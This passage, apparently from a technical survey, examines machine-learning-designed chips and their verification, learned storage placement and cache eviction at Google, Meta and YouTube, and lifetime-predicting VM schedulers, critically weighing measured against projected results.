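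| | Redwood Nano on the FPGA (measured) | Redwood at 8 nm (projected) | Jetson Orin Nano (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 250 MHz | – | 1,020 MHz |
| Tokens per second | 12.1 | 49 | 28 |
| Power | – | 1.335 W | 2.59 W |
| Tokens per joule | – | 36.7 | 10.8 |

In the measurements, Redwood is less than half as fast as the Jetson. The 3.4 figure comes from comparing the measured Jetson with a Redwood chip that doesn't exist yet. A curator's note published with the abstract of *Redwood* wrongly lists the result under "Measured silicon numbers".

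Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, explains that the company used its FPGA measurements to calibrate an estimate for Samsung's 8-nanometre process, the same class of process as the Jetson's. The company appears to have estimated speed by scaling only for clock speed. Multiplying 12.1 tokens by the clock-speed ratio, 1,020/250, gives 49.4, so the company probably assumed that the finished chip would run at the Jetson's clock speed and everything else would keep pace.

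Both assumptions could fail. A chip has to read nearly all of a language model's weights to produce each token, so running four times as fast also requires memory that delivers data four times as fast. The clock speed is also uncertain, because Architect Labs hasn't finished Redwood's physical design. The company's newer processor, Frostbite, reached 800 MHz in early synthesis but only 500 MHz in the final layout, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*. The same proportional drop would leave Redwood at about 31 tokens per second, barely ahead of the Jetson. Performance per watt would fall less, since a chip uses less power at a lower clock speed.

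The power estimate is harder to check. An FPGA uses much more power than a dedicated chip with the same circuit, so the 1.335 watts must come from a model. On Frostbite, the company's early power estimates were off by nearly 250% at worst until an automated loop corrected them against the circuit design. *What the Architect Owns*, a textbook chapter on AI-assisted chip design, warns against confusing a quick estimate of average power with the evidence needed for a final commitment.

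The Jetson's 2.59 watts also seems low for a complete computer. The Jetson's successor, the Orin Nano 2, runs in a 15-watt mode (NVIDIA, 2026), so the 2.59 watts may cover only part of the module. If the projection for Redwood leaves out different parts, the ratio changes.

Redwood will also face newer competition by the time anyone can buy it. NVIDIA announced the Orin Nano 2 in the same week as Redwood and says it uses 40% less power than its predecessor at equal performance. If both companies' claims hold and refer to the same older Jetson, Redwood's advantage in performance per watt falls from 3.4 times to about 2 times. According to Buntz, the new Jetson should arrive in the first half of 2027.

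### A processor with a new instruction set

Frostbite is a more ambitious design because the agents also worked out its instruction set and architecture. People chose the programs it had to run well. The agents read research papers, wrote models in Python and produced a 141-page plan, which the company deleted after the first RTL was written because many of the numbers were physically impossible. The agents then tested 58 ideas on a software model that ran about 200 times faster than the RTL simulation, and kept 37.

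In simulation at 7 nanometres, a cluster of four Frostbite units delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional processor core, averaged over 25 programs. The company says it can't name the other core for legal reasons, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. The ratio was 6.02 on the 10 programs the agents had used for tuning and 3.83 on the 15 they hadn't, and on one program it was only 1.15. Some of the average gain therefore comes from fitting the design to the tuning programs, but most of it carried over to the others.

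Unlike OpenAI's Jalapeño, none of the four main designs had become a chip at the time of these reports:

| Design | Agent's working time | Clock | Process | Furthest stage reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore | 12 hours | 1.48 GHz | ASAP7, a 7 nm research model | Finished layout |
| VerTQ | 80 hours | 125 MHz | FPGA | FPGA layout, tested in simulation |
| Redwood | Under 2 weeks | 250 MHz | FPGA | Running on an FPGA |
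| Frostbite | – | 500 MHz | Simulated 7 nm | Finished layout |

### Why passing tests doesn't prove a design correct

Architect Labs reports that every block of Redwood reached 95% coverage. Code coverage is the share of the RTL that the tests exercised, and functional coverage is the share of situations on a prepared list that came up during testing. Both measure how much the tests tried, not how much of the block's behaviour is correct, so a block can score 100% on both and still contain a fault.

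Suppose a circuit subtracts one 32-bit number from another and gives a wrong answer only when the two are identical. Almost any test runs all its code, so code coverage reaches 100% immediately, but two random 32-bit numbers are identical only once in about 4.3 billion pairs. Design Conductor checked its floating-point adder with 918,000 test cases, and that many random pairs would have about a 1 in 4,700 chance of exposing the fault. Engineers therefore add special cases such as equal inputs, as Design Conductor also did, but these only catch faults in cases that a person or model identified in advance.

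The 918,000 tests cover only about one in 20 trillion of the adder's possible inputs. A processor is even harder to test because its behaviour also depends on what it did before. VerCore's registers alone hold 992 bits that programs can change, so they have 2⁹⁹² possible contents. The jump fault appeared only when other instructions were right behind the jump in the pipeline. Other faults may appear only in a much rarer sequence, such as a multiplication followed by a branch while the processor is waiting for memory.

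Tests also need correct expected results. If an agent misreads the specification and then writes both the circuit and its tests, the two can agree on the same mistake. Spike reduced this risk for VerCore because other people had written it. VerTQ was harder to check because it uses less precise arithmetic than the software version, so its results differ slightly. The agent had to decide whether each difference came from rounding or from a fault. Most were acceptable, but one came from a formula for exponentials that was too inaccurate for some inputs, and the agent replaced the formula.

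A missed fault costs much more in a manufactured chip than in software. Krishna and colleagues put a set of masks, the patterns for printing a chip, at over $30 million for a 2-nanometre process, and nobody can fix the finished chip with a software update. An FPGA is good for finding faults because it runs far faster than a simulation and engineers can reprogram it, but it can't show whether the manufactured chip will meet its timing or stay within its power limit.

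Formal proof can cover every input, but it requires an exact statement of what the circuit should do. Equivalence checking uses an existing circuit as that statement, but a new processor has no earlier circuit to compare against. For Frostbite, Architect Labs had the agents write the specification in the company's own language, which translates into Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. This prevents many errors that English allows, though a precise specification can still describe the wrong behaviour.

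*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project that took proof further than Verkor did. The strength of verification is stated exactly for each layer. One person, using commercial AI products, directed a group of AI agents and went from an application to a tape-out in five weeks, whereas earlier verified systems had taken expert teams years. VerCore and Redwood had not reached tape-out, which this project did on a community shuttle, a manufacturing run that small projects share.

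### What carries over to the next design

Design Conductor keeps notes in a permanent memory and consults them when it reads new requirements or starts on unfamiliar code, so it can use what it learned earlier in the same project. But Krishna and colleagues give each customer's design a separate copy of the system and let no code or memories pass between customers. This protects trade secrets, but it also prevents the system from applying lessons from one company's chip to another's.

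The agent can change the order of its steps to suit a project, but Krishna and colleagues don't report that it rewrites its own scaffold the way the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Verkor's engineers rebuilt the scaffold for the second version and switched to language models released in April 2026. They credit both changes for the improvement but don't test them separately, so part of the progress may come from better general models.

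Architect Labs ran Qwen3 on Redwood, connected the model to its design system and had it look for ways to speed up its own operations. According to *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*, the model found several improvements to the circuit's timing and to the kernels. The company calls the experiment an early form of recursive self-improvement.

This puts Redwood among the tools that improve the hardware or software behind their own model. However, Qwen3's weights stayed the same, so a faster Redwood would speed up the model's answers without improving them. The extra speed could still help if it let the model try more ideas in the same time. To show that the gains build on each other, Architect Labs would have to run Qwen3 on the improved Redwood and show that it finds larger improvements, or finds them faster, than it did on the first version.

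## Deciding where data is stored

Data centres keep most of their data on hard disks, which are cheap, and a small part on flash, which is fast but expensive. The better place for a file depends on how long it will exist and how much programs will read and write it. The storage software doesn't have this information when a file arrives, so it has to predict it, and machine learning can make the predictions more accurate. Engineers can discard a bad chip layout before it does any harm, but a storage system has to act within milliseconds, with nobody checking each decision. It therefore needs a way to limit the harm from wrong predictions.

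### Flash or disk

A hard disk has to move an arm into position before each read or write. Wong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Baleen*, a study of flash storage at Meta, put the limit at about 100 operations per second for each disk. Flash has no arm and handles far more, but a terabyte of it costs about ten times as much, and every write wears it out a little. Putting a file on flash therefore saves money only if the file is busy enough:

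```
saving        = cost on disk - cost on flash
cost on disk  = disk space + disk time
cost on flash = flash space + wear
```

In *A Bring-Your-Own-Model Approach for ML-Driven Storage Placement in Warehouse-Scale Computers*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) use a fuller version at Google that also counts servers and network traffic.

In an invented example, four files arrive together and last a day. Space costs 0.1 cents per gigabyte on disk and 0.5 cents on flash, and writing a gigabyte to flash costs 0.1 cents in wear.

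| File | Size (GB) | Cost on disk: space + time | Cost on flash: space + wear | Saving (cents) | Saving per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 8 + 80 = 88 | 40 + 8 = 48 | 40 | 0.50 |
| B | 40 | 4 + 56 = 60 | 20 + 4 = 24 | 36 | 0.90 |
| C | 20 | 2 + 34 = 36 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 24 | 1.20 |
| D | 60 | 6 + 15 = 21 | 30 + 6 = 36 | −15 | −0.25 |

With 80 GB of flash, ranking the files by saving per gigabyte selects C and B, which together save 60 cents. Ranking by total saving would select A, which fills the flash and saves only 40 cents. Accepting files in order of arrival could save even less. If D came first, only C would still fit, and the two would save 9 cents.

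Ranking by saving per gigabyte isn't always best either. With 100 GB of flash, it would still select C and B, leaving too little room for A, even though A and C would save more (64 cents). A solver can find the exact optimum if it has all the costs in advance. Yang and colleagues gave a solver this information for past jobs, and its placements saved 5.06 times as much as a leading heuristic. Real files are also created and deleted at different times. If C lasted only an hour, its 20 GB would be free for other files for the rest of the day, so small, busy, short-lived files are the best candidates for flash.

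### Predicting lifetime and traffic

Yang and colleagues studied the temporary files that large data-processing programs write between one step and the next. In some Google clusters, these files account for up to 35% of storage resources. Many of the programs run repeatedly, so a model can learn from earlier runs. Its inputs are the average size, lifetime and traffic of those runs, the names of the program and the step, the number of workers, and the hour and weekday.

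Yang and colleagues tested a simple prediction-based rule from a 2021 paper as a baseline. A model predicts the mean and standard deviation of a file's lifetime, and the system puts the file on flash if the two add up to less than a set limit. For example, if the limit is four hours and the model predicts a mean of two hours with a standard deviation of one, the sum is three hours, so the file goes on flash. If the file still exists after three hours, the system removes it from flash.

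Yang and colleagues' own method sorts jobs into 15 classes instead of predicting exact numbers. A job is one exchange of data between two steps and may involve several files. Class 0 is for jobs that would cost more on flash, like file D. Classes 1 to 14 rank the rest by traffic density, which is a job's total traffic divided by the most space it takes up. The model is a set of up to 300 small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. It needs about 4 milliseconds per job, compared with 99 for a larger neural network in earlier work.

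### Bring your own model

In this design, each application has its own small model, which labels every job with a class. The storage layer, which serves all applications, compares the class with a threshold. If the threshold is 10, jobs in classes 10 to 14 go to flash and the rest go to disk.

The storage layer adjusts the threshold based on the share of traffic meant for flash that went to disk because the flash was full. In one setting that Yang and colleagues tried, it raises the threshold by one when this share exceeds 15% and lowers it by one when the share falls below 1%. The model therefore doesn't need to predict how much flash will be free.

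The work is split because applications change much faster than storage systems. A team may rename its files or rewrite a step at any time, but engineers update the storage system slowly because so much depends on it. If they released one central model with the storage system, it would be out of date by the time it was released, and if they updated it separately, it would get less testing than the software around it. A small model can change along with its application, and if it fails, it affects only that application's files.

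Yang and colleagues trained their models on one week of production records and tested them on the following week. They simulated ten clusters of thousands of machines each, with enough flash for 1% of peak demand. Their method saved 2.59 times as much as the best baseline on average, and up to 3.47 times as much. The baselines included first-come, first-served placement, the lifetime rule and an adaptation of CacheSack, which controls what enters Google's flash caches.

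Merchant's *CacheSack* describes a system that divides traffic into categories and estimates the benefits and costs of different admission rules for each. The system reduced total cost by 7.7% compared with earlier fixed rules, according to StorageNewsletter's *CacheSack, Theory and Experience of Google Admission Optimization for Datacenter Flash Caches* (2023). This makes it a serious baseline, although adapting it to a slightly different problem may have made it less effective.

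Yang and colleagues put the additional saving at 3.22% of storage costs, which is smaller than the multiples suggest but still a lot of money for a company of Google's size. The advantage shrinks when more flash is available. In a test with enough flash for 10% of peak demand, their method saved 12.7% and the best baseline saved 10.7%.

The team also ran a prototype on 320 servers in a real cluster. It saved 1.14% with enough flash for 1% of peak demand and 2.48% with enough for 20%, compared with about 0.26% and 1.4% for first-come, first-served placement. Some of the prototype's programs suited flash and the others suited disk, which probably made them easier to sort, and the team didn't run the stronger baselines there. The main tests used one model per cluster instead of one per application, so they don't fully test the idea in the paper's title.

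The model's accuracy is a poor proxy for how much it saves. It picked the correct class only 36% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing, but when Yang and colleagues replaced its predictions with the correct classes, savings didn't necessarily improve. For example, confusing classes 12 and 13 makes no difference if the threshold is 10. In the test with 10% flash, a model with only two classes was right 73% of the time but saved 9.25%, less than the best baseline, while the 15-class model was right 32% of the time and saved 12.7%.

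A job still runs if it is put in the wrong class. If a busy job ends up on disk, Google misses a saving, but the job runs at the speed its programmers expected, since they wrote it for disks. If a quiet job ends up on flash, it takes up space that would be better used for other jobs.

### What YouTube keeps in memory

A cache is a small, fast store for copies of data from a larger, slower one. When the cache is full, the software has to evict something to make room. YouTube's servers have used a learned eviction rule for their main memory since early 2022, and *HALP* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works.

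Ideally, a cache evicts the item whose next request is furthest in the future. If it holds video pieces X, Y and Z, and viewers will request Y, then X, then Z, it should evict Z. A common heuristic evicts the least recently used item, which could be Y.

HALP uses this heuristic to pick four candidates that nobody has requested for a while. A small neural network then makes three knockout comparisons between pairs to find the one viewers are least likely to request again soon. The three comparisons take about 2 microseconds. An earlier learned method that scored 64 candidates needed about 60 microseconds.

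The training examples come from ordinary traffic. HALP records each pair it compares and tracks which item viewers request first. If they request X before Y, Y was the better one to evict, and the pair becomes a training example. HALP updates the network's weights after every 1,024 examples, and engineers don't have to start the updates. Each server starts with random weights and learns from its own viewers' requests. An untrained network can't do much harm, because it can only choose among four items the heuristic has already picked.

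In production, HALP cut the share of requested data that was missing from memory at busy times by an average of 9.1%, while using 1.8% more processor time per request. Videos started about 1.2% sooner. Gummadi and Chen (2023), in *Preference learning with automated feedback for cache eviction*, also report a 6% rise in the memory hit rate, the share of requests that the cache can answer.

These measurements come from live traffic, where identical machines on the same rack can differ by up to 10%. Song and colleagues estimated this noise by comparing machines running the old rule with one another, then statistically removed it from the comparison with HALP. After this correction, almost no racks did worse with HALP. Disk delays still got up to 5% longer in some places, probably because HALP minimises the number of missing bytes rather than the number of missing items.

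HALP's advantage may not carry over to other services. On a public record of Wikipedia traffic, it did best at only one of five cache sizes, and rules without machine learning did best at two. Song and colleagues explain that past popularity reliably predicts future requests on Wikipedia but less so on YouTube, where people watch the pieces of a video in order.

### What enters a flash cache

Writing to flash wears it out, so a flash cache has to be more selective than a cache in main memory, which can accept everything and decide later what to keep. In Meta's records, copying all requested data that wasn't already in the cache to flash would have written up to 43 times the drive's capacity every day. At that rate, a drive rated for writes of three times its capacity a day over five years would last about four months.

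Wong and colleagues' system, Baleen, uses decision trees to predict which data is worth writing to the cache and which neighbouring data to fetch with it. Their early versions raised the hit rate but also increased the time the disks spent working, because some hits save much more disk time than others. On their test disks, positioning the arm takes 11.5 milliseconds, and each megabyte read takes about 7 more. A hit on 0.128 MB saves about 12 milliseconds, whereas a hit on 8 MB saves about 67. In one test, fetching extra data after every miss raised the hit rate from 46% to 47%, but average disk time rose from 67% to 73% of what it would be without a cache. Wong and colleagues therefore switched the objective from hit rate to disk time.

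The researchers trained Baleen on the first day of each of seven records of Meta's traffic and tested it on the remaining days. Peak disk time, which determines how many disks Meta has to buy, was 12% lower than with a simple rule that rejects data the first time and admits it the second. A version that also chose how much to write to flash cut the estimated total cost by 17%. These results come from simulations, which the researchers checked against a test machine, and the cost estimate uses public figures instead of Meta's real prices.

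If Baleen admits data that nobody requests again, it wastes a write and some space. If it rejects useful data, the next request has to go to disk, but Baleen can admit the data then.

### Memory allocation by lifetime

When a C++ program needs memory for an object, an allocator picks an address, and the object stays there until the program deletes it. The operating system hands out memory in pages and can take a page back only when it is empty. Servers run faster with 2-megabyte pages than with 4-kilobyte pages, but a single long-lived object can prevent the operating system from taking back a whole page.

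Maas, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning and Lifetime-Based Resource Management for Memory Allocation and Beyond*, show that large pages are far more likely than small ones to contain a long-lived object. If one object in 10,000 is long-lived and the average object takes up 64 bytes, fewer than 1% of small pages contain a long-lived object, compared with 96% of large pages.

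The memory allocator LLAMA puts objects with similar predicted lifetimes on the same page. It uses lifetime classes a factor of ten apart: up to 10 milliseconds, up to 100 milliseconds, up to 1 second and so on. A neural network predicts each object's class from the stack trace, the list of functions that led to the request for memory. The network processes this list like a sentence. Running it for every object would take far too long, so LLAMA stores its predictions and reuses them. On an image-processing server, LLAMA found a stored prediction 95% of the time.

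As objects disappear from a page, LLAMA fills the gaps with objects from shorter classes, which should be gone before the rest. Each page also has a deadline in case a prediction is too short. A page for 1-second objects might have to be empty two seconds after it fills up. If one object lasts 15 seconds, the page misses this deadline, and LLAMA moves it to the 10-second class with a new deadline 20 seconds later. The object then disappears in time, and the operating system gets the page back. If a prediction is too long, the page may empty early.

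In tests on four server programs, LLAMA reduced wasted memory by 19% to 78% compared with Google's allocator, TCMalloc. The image server needed 153 megabytes for its objects. It took up 664 megabytes with TCMalloc and 446 with LLAMA, so the waste fell by 43%, from 511 megabytes to 293. However, the server took about 12.5% longer to answer each query with LLAMA. LLAMA was an untuned research prototype, so a production version might be faster. Google has since used some of the insights in TCMalloc without machine learning, and Maas and colleagues cite an estimated 1% gain in throughput across the company's machines. Job schedulers have a similar packing problem with virtual machines.

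### AlphaEvolve and the cost of rewriting data

Google has also used AlphaEvolve, which searches for better code, to improve storage rules, including a set used by its Spanner database. Spanner stores data in log-structured merge trees, which collect new entries in memory and, once there are enough, write them out as a sorted file. The database doesn't edit old files, so a changed entry goes into a newer file, and a lookup may have to check several. To limit the number of files, the database sometimes merges some into a larger one and drops outdated entries, which is called compaction.

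Every merge writes the same data again. Write amplification is the amount of data the database writes to storage divided by the amount users asked it to write. Suppose 16 GB of new entries arrive in batches of 1 GB, and no entry replaces another:

| Merging rule | Data written (GB) | Write amplification | Most files left to check between merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never merge | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Merge whenever there are four files of the same size | 48 | 3 | 6 |
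| Merge everything after each batch | 151 | 9.4 | 1 |

With the second rule, the database writes each gigabyte three times, first when it arrives, then in a 4 GB file and finally in a 16 GB file. Merging more often makes lookups faster but adds writes, so the best rule depends on how people use the database.

In their May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve refined Spanner's compaction heuristics and cut write amplification by 20%. In the example, write amplification would fall from 3 to 2.4. They also say that AlphaEvolve found more efficient cache replacement rules in two days, a task that had previously taken people months.

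Both figures come from Google, which has published few details to support them. The update leaves out Spanner's original write amplification, whether lookups became slower, which cache was involved and how much better the new rules are. The two days may not include the time people spent building the evaluator. The finished rules are ordinary code, which engineers can read and test before using it.

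### When workloads change

A model trained on old records makes worse predictions over time as teams rewrite their programs and users change their habits, a problem called drift. To measure one cause of drift, Maas and colleagues compared stack traces from different versions of a program. For versions a week apart, 58% of the traces matched exactly, but for versions five months apart, only 0.38% did, so a table of old lifetimes would have been nearly useless. LLAMA's model was still right at least 80% of the time on the other version, probably because many of the words in the function names were still the same.

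Yang and colleagues tested their storage models on workloads that were not in the training data. Leaving out a major user or program made little difference to the savings, but a model trained on a cluster with unusual workloads did worse on other clusters. They tested only on the week right after training, so it isn't clear how well the models would work months later.

Retraining doesn't always solve the problem. In three years of using learned caches at Meta, Wong and colleagues found that models often worked best when new and slowly got worse, even when engineers retrained them on the same kinds of input. Baleen, which the team designed mainly with records from 2019, seems to hold up better. It also beat the older rules on records from 2021 and 2023, though the team trained it afresh on the first day of each record.

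HALP learns continuously, which also saves engineers from managing separate training runs and model versions. But in Song and colleagues' simulations, updating HALP's weights once every 100 million examples instead of after every example raised misses by less than 0.2%. The comparison covered only three days, so frequent updates may matter more over longer periods or when traffic changes suddenly. YouTube keeps 1% of its machines on the old rule and alerts engineers if the machines with HALP do worse.

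| System | When it changes | What limits the damage from a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Bring-your-own-model placement | People retrain the model; the threshold moves in use | Programs can run at disk speed |
| HALP | The weights change in use, every 1,024 examples | A heuristic picks the candidates, and an alarm compares HALP with the old rule |
| Baleen | People retrain the model | Rejected data gets another chance at the next request |
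| LLAMA | People retrain the model and rebuild the program | Deadlines move pages to a longer class |
| AlphaEvolve's compaction rules | People run a new search and install the code | A poor merge costs time or extra writes, but no data |

HALP is the only one of these systems that keeps learning while in use. But its learning method and its limit of four candidates change only when engineers release new code.

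## Assigning computing jobs to machines

Google's cluster manager, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines across the company's whole fleet. Machine learning has contributed a short packing rule, found by AlphaEvolve, and a model that predicts how long customers' virtual machines will run. Google reports gains from both in production.

### Free memory and no processor

Every job needs some processor time, which schedulers count in cores, and some memory, and it needs both on the same machine. Suppose two empty machines have 16 cores and 64 GB of memory each, and four jobs arrive in this order:

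| Job | Cores | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 8 | 16 |
| P2 | 8 | 16 |
| M1 | 8 | 48 |
| M2 | 8 | 48 |

Together the jobs need 32 cores and 128 GB of memory, exactly what the two machines have. If the scheduler fills machine 1 first, P1 and P2 take all its cores and leave 32 GB of memory that no job can use, a stranded resource. M1 then goes on machine 2, leaving 8 cores and 16 GB free there. M2 needs 8 cores and 48 GB, which is the total still free, but the memory is split between the two machines, so M2 has to wait. If P2 had gone on machine 2 instead, all four jobs would have fitted.

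Spreading jobs out can also go wrong. If the third job had needed a whole machine, it would have fitted only if P1 and P2 were both on machine 1. *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025) reports that Borg's first scoring method spread tasks evenly across machines, which left free capacity in fragments too small for large jobs. If machines are packed tightly instead, the scheduler may have to remove other jobs from a machine when one job needs more than its owner requested.

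### The rule that AlphaEvolve found

Borg first rules out the machines that can't run a job, then scores the rest. Novikov and colleagues used an early version of AlphaEvolve to improve one of the scoring functions, starting from the one in production. The function receives four numbers: the cores and memory that the job requires, and the cores and memory that the machine has free. AlphaEvolve's version is short:

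```
def alpha_evolve_score(required, free):
    cpu_residual = required.cpu / free.cpu
    mem_residual = required.mem / free.mem

    return -1.0 * (cpu_residual + mem_residual +
                   mem_residual / cpu_residual +
                   cpu_residual / mem_residual)
```

Despite their names, the two "residuals" are the shares of the machine's free cores and free memory that the job would use. The machine with the highest score gets the job. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two total 2 when the shares are equal and more when they differ, so they favour machines whose free cores and memory are in the same proportion as the job's needs.

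In the example, P1 is already on machine 1 when P2 arrives:

| Machine | Free | Share of cores | Share of memory | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 cores, 48 GB | 1 | 0.33 | −(1 + 0.33 + 0.33 + 3) = −4.67 |
| 2 | 16 cores, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.25 | −(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 2) = −3.25 |

P2 goes on machine 2, and M1 and M2 then fit exactly. On its own, the rule would do badly if the next job needed a whole machine, but Borg combines the score with other objectives.

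Novikov and colleagues scored candidate rules in a simulator that replays past snapshots of Google's jobs and machines. They then tested the best one on recent snapshots that the search had not used. It beat the rule Google was using, so Google installed it across the fleet. Measurements there confirmed the simulation results. On average, the new rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources that would otherwise be stranded. By May 2025, it had been in production for over a year.

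The 0.7% is Google's own figure, reported without a margin of error. Novikov and colleagues don't show the old rule, so it is hard to judge how much room for improvement it left. One of the simpler searches that Gideoni and colleagues tested might also have found a formula this short, but nobody has reported trying them on this problem.

Google deployed a fixed rule. Borg uses it to place jobs without running AlphaEvolve, and the rule doesn't learn from the results. The search fitted the rule to Google's jobs and machines, so people may have to run a new search if those change much.

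### Why Google didn't use a neural network

Google could have trained a neural network by reinforcement learning to score the machines. Novikov and colleagues say they chose AlphaEvolve because its code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They give no figures for the comparison, so outsiders can't check whether the code performed better.

The other reasons are easier to accept. An engineer who wonders why P2 went to machine 2 can work out both scores by hand, as in the table. A neural network's choice would depend on many weights, so engineers would have to test it on many cases to find out how it behaves. The formula also makes extreme cases predictable. For example, a machine gets a very low score for a job that would take nearly all of its free memory but hardly any of its cores. Predictability matters more for a scheduler than for most software, since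 a fault in Borg could affect everything that runs on it.

Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a working scheduler, Decima, in *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2018). Decima schedules data-processing jobs, which can have hundreds of stages, some dependent on the results of others. A simple heuristic such as running the shortest job first makes poor use of this structure. Decima represents each job as a graph of its stages and their dependencies, and processes it with a graph neural network, as AlphaChip does with a circuit. Training starts with short streams of jobs and gradually moves on to longer ones, according to *A Survey on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Data Processing and Analytics* (2021).

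Mao and colleagues concluded that a system can learn complex scheduling policies and that these policies are efficient. They used data from a production cluster at Alibaba, but their scheduler, Decima, appears to have remained a research system.

### Predictions for an ordinary scheduler

Microsoft and Google have had more success in production with models that predict something about a job and leave the decision to ordinary code. Microsoft's Resource Central, from 2017, is an early example. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer that a customer rents, and several usually share one physical machine, called a host. In *Resource Central*, Cortez, Bonde and colleagues found that a customer's past VMs were a good guide to future ones. Their system learns offline from old records and supplies predictions to other programs while those programs run.

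One of these programs was the VM scheduler of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Cortez and colleagues modified it to oversubscribe servers, or promise customers more capacity than a server has, assuming they won't all use their share at once. In tests on records of real VMs, the predictions let servers do more work without running out of physical resources. A Microsoft speaker later described placing Resource Central "right at the center of Microsoft Azure" in a keynote at the Cloud Intelligence Workshop. As described in 2017, Resource Central is a model that people retrain.

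Google's users also tend to request more than they need. *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* cites studies in which they overestimated in over 90% of cases and wasted up to 98% of the requested resource in some. A packing rule can't fix this, because it packs jobs by the amounts requested. Google's Autopilot, a production system described in 2020, automatically sets and adjusts jobs' limits based on their past use, but people write the method it follows.

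Microsoft's next step was a 2023 scheduler called Lifetime Alignment, described in *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024). It predicts each VM's lifetime once, when the customer starts it, and tries to put VMs that should end around the same time on the same host, so that the host empties sooner. The method worked well with accurate predictions but badly with inaccurate ones, so Microsoft deployed a more cautious version that uses the predictions only to adjust its packing scores.

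### Revising a prediction

Ling and colleagues built Google's solution to this problem. Cloud providers want empty hosts because they can use them for very large VMs, install updates on them without disturbing anyone, or switch them to a low-power mode. A single long-lived VM can keep a host occupied for months. If each prediction that a VM will be short-lived has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the scheduler puts 70 such VMs on a host over time, the chance of at least one mistake is about 50%.

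At Google, 88% of virtual machines (VMs) last less than an hour, but they use only 2% of the resources, so they hardly matter for scheduling. Short-lived and long-lived VMs can look identical at the start, which makes it hard to tell them apart. Suppose that of 100 similar VMs, 95 run for one hour and five run for 100 hours. The average is about six hours, which is wrong for all of them. But if a VM is still running after two hours, it must be one of the five, and the scheduler should predict that it will run for another 98.

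Google's model therefore takes the VM's running time so far as an input, along with its size, location, priority and other details. In one group of real VMs, the expected lifetime at the start was 0.2 days. After one day, the expected *remaining* time was four days, and after seven days it was ten. To teach the model this pattern, Ling and colleagues made several training examples from each past VM, taken at different points in its lifetime. The model is a set of 2,000 small decision trees, the same type of model as in Google's storage placement.

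NILAS, the scheduler that uses these predictions, estimates when the last VM on each host should end, and then how much longer a new VM would keep the host occupied. Suppose a new VM should run for 6 hours and 10 minutes, and two hosts should become empty in 5 and 20 hours. The new VM would keep the first host occupied for an extra 70 minutes but add no time to the second, so NILAS ranks the second higher. It only decides between hosts that score equally on Borg's more important criteria.

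If VMs outlast their predicted lifetimes, a scheduler that predicts only once keeps treating their host as about to become empty. NILAS corrects this error by updating its predictions. This requires a fast model, and Google's makes a prediction in about 9 microseconds, 780 times faster than Microsoft's, which runs on separate servers. Google built its model into the Borg program, partly because separate servers would have needed Borg to run, and Borg would have needed them for predictions.

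The model's weights stay the same while it is in use, and only its input changes as a VM gets older. Ling and colleagues found that accuracy remained high for about a month, after which the model needed retraining on recent data. People retrain the model NILAS uses and test each new version together with the rest of Borg before release.

### What the predictions gained

NILAS has run in production since early 2024. Ling and colleagues first tried it in five pools of hosts. C2 and E2 are two of Google's VM product families. E2 is cheaper and lets VMs share unused resources.

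| Pool | Comparison | Rise in the share of empty hosts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| C2, first trial | Half the hosts with NILAS, half without | 2.3 |
| C2, second trial | Half with, half without | 2.7 |
| C2, third trial | Half with, half without | 9.2 |
| C2, whole pool | Estimate of what would have happened without NILAS | 4.9 (95% interval: 0.54 to 9.2) |
| E2, whole pool | Same | 6.1 (95% interval: 1.9 to 10.0) |

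The gain varied widely between pools, and the intervals for the last two are wide. After NILAS went into use across the fleet for one VM family, the share of empty hosts for that family rose by about 4 percentage points. In the whole-pool C2 trial, stranded processor capacity also fell by 3% and stranded memory by 2%, though the intervals reach almost to zero. Ling and colleagues say that one extra percentage point of empty hosts can be worth 1% of a cluster's capacity if the company uses those hosts or switches them off, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.7% from AlphaEvolve's rule.

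*Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, 2025) reports only simulated results for the project's two other algorithms. The first, also called LAVA, fills the gaps on a host with VMs that should last no more than about a tenth as long as the host's longest-running ones, so a wrong prediction is unlikely to keep the host occupied for longer. If a host misses its deadline for becoming empty, LAVA moves it to a longer lifetime class, an idea borrowed from the memory allocator LLAMA. When engineers need to clear a host, the second algorithm, LARS, moves the longest-lived VMs first, so that some of the others end before they have to be moved. This avoided about 4.5% of moves, but the simulation used perfect knowledge of lifetimes, so the real reduction would probably be smaller.

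Simulations of 24 C2 pools over seven weeks show how much of the gain comes from revising predictions:

| Scheduler | More empty hosts, with the real model (points) | More empty hosts, with perfect predictions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's method, as rebuilt by Google | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| NILAS | 6.1 | 9.5 |
| LAVA | 6.5 | – |

Most of the benefit comes from using lifetimes at all, since Microsoft's method with one-time predictions already achieves 5.0 of the 6.1 points. The 2-point difference in the last column cannot come from revising predictions, because a perfect prediction never needs revising, though Ling and colleagues take it as confirmation that revised predictions are better than one-time ones. One possible cause is that the rebuilt Microsoft method only sorts VMs into those that last more or less than two hours, whereas NILAS uses finer steps. This may also explain part of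 the difference with the real model.

### Predicting a cluster's efficiency from text

Google also wants to know how a change to Borg's settings would affect a whole cluster. Its simulator can replay a real cluster's state and calculate the resulting efficiency, which is the number of instructions machines carry out per unit of computing resource used. But one run takes 1 to 18 hours, so testing 100 settings one after another would take between four days and two and a half months.

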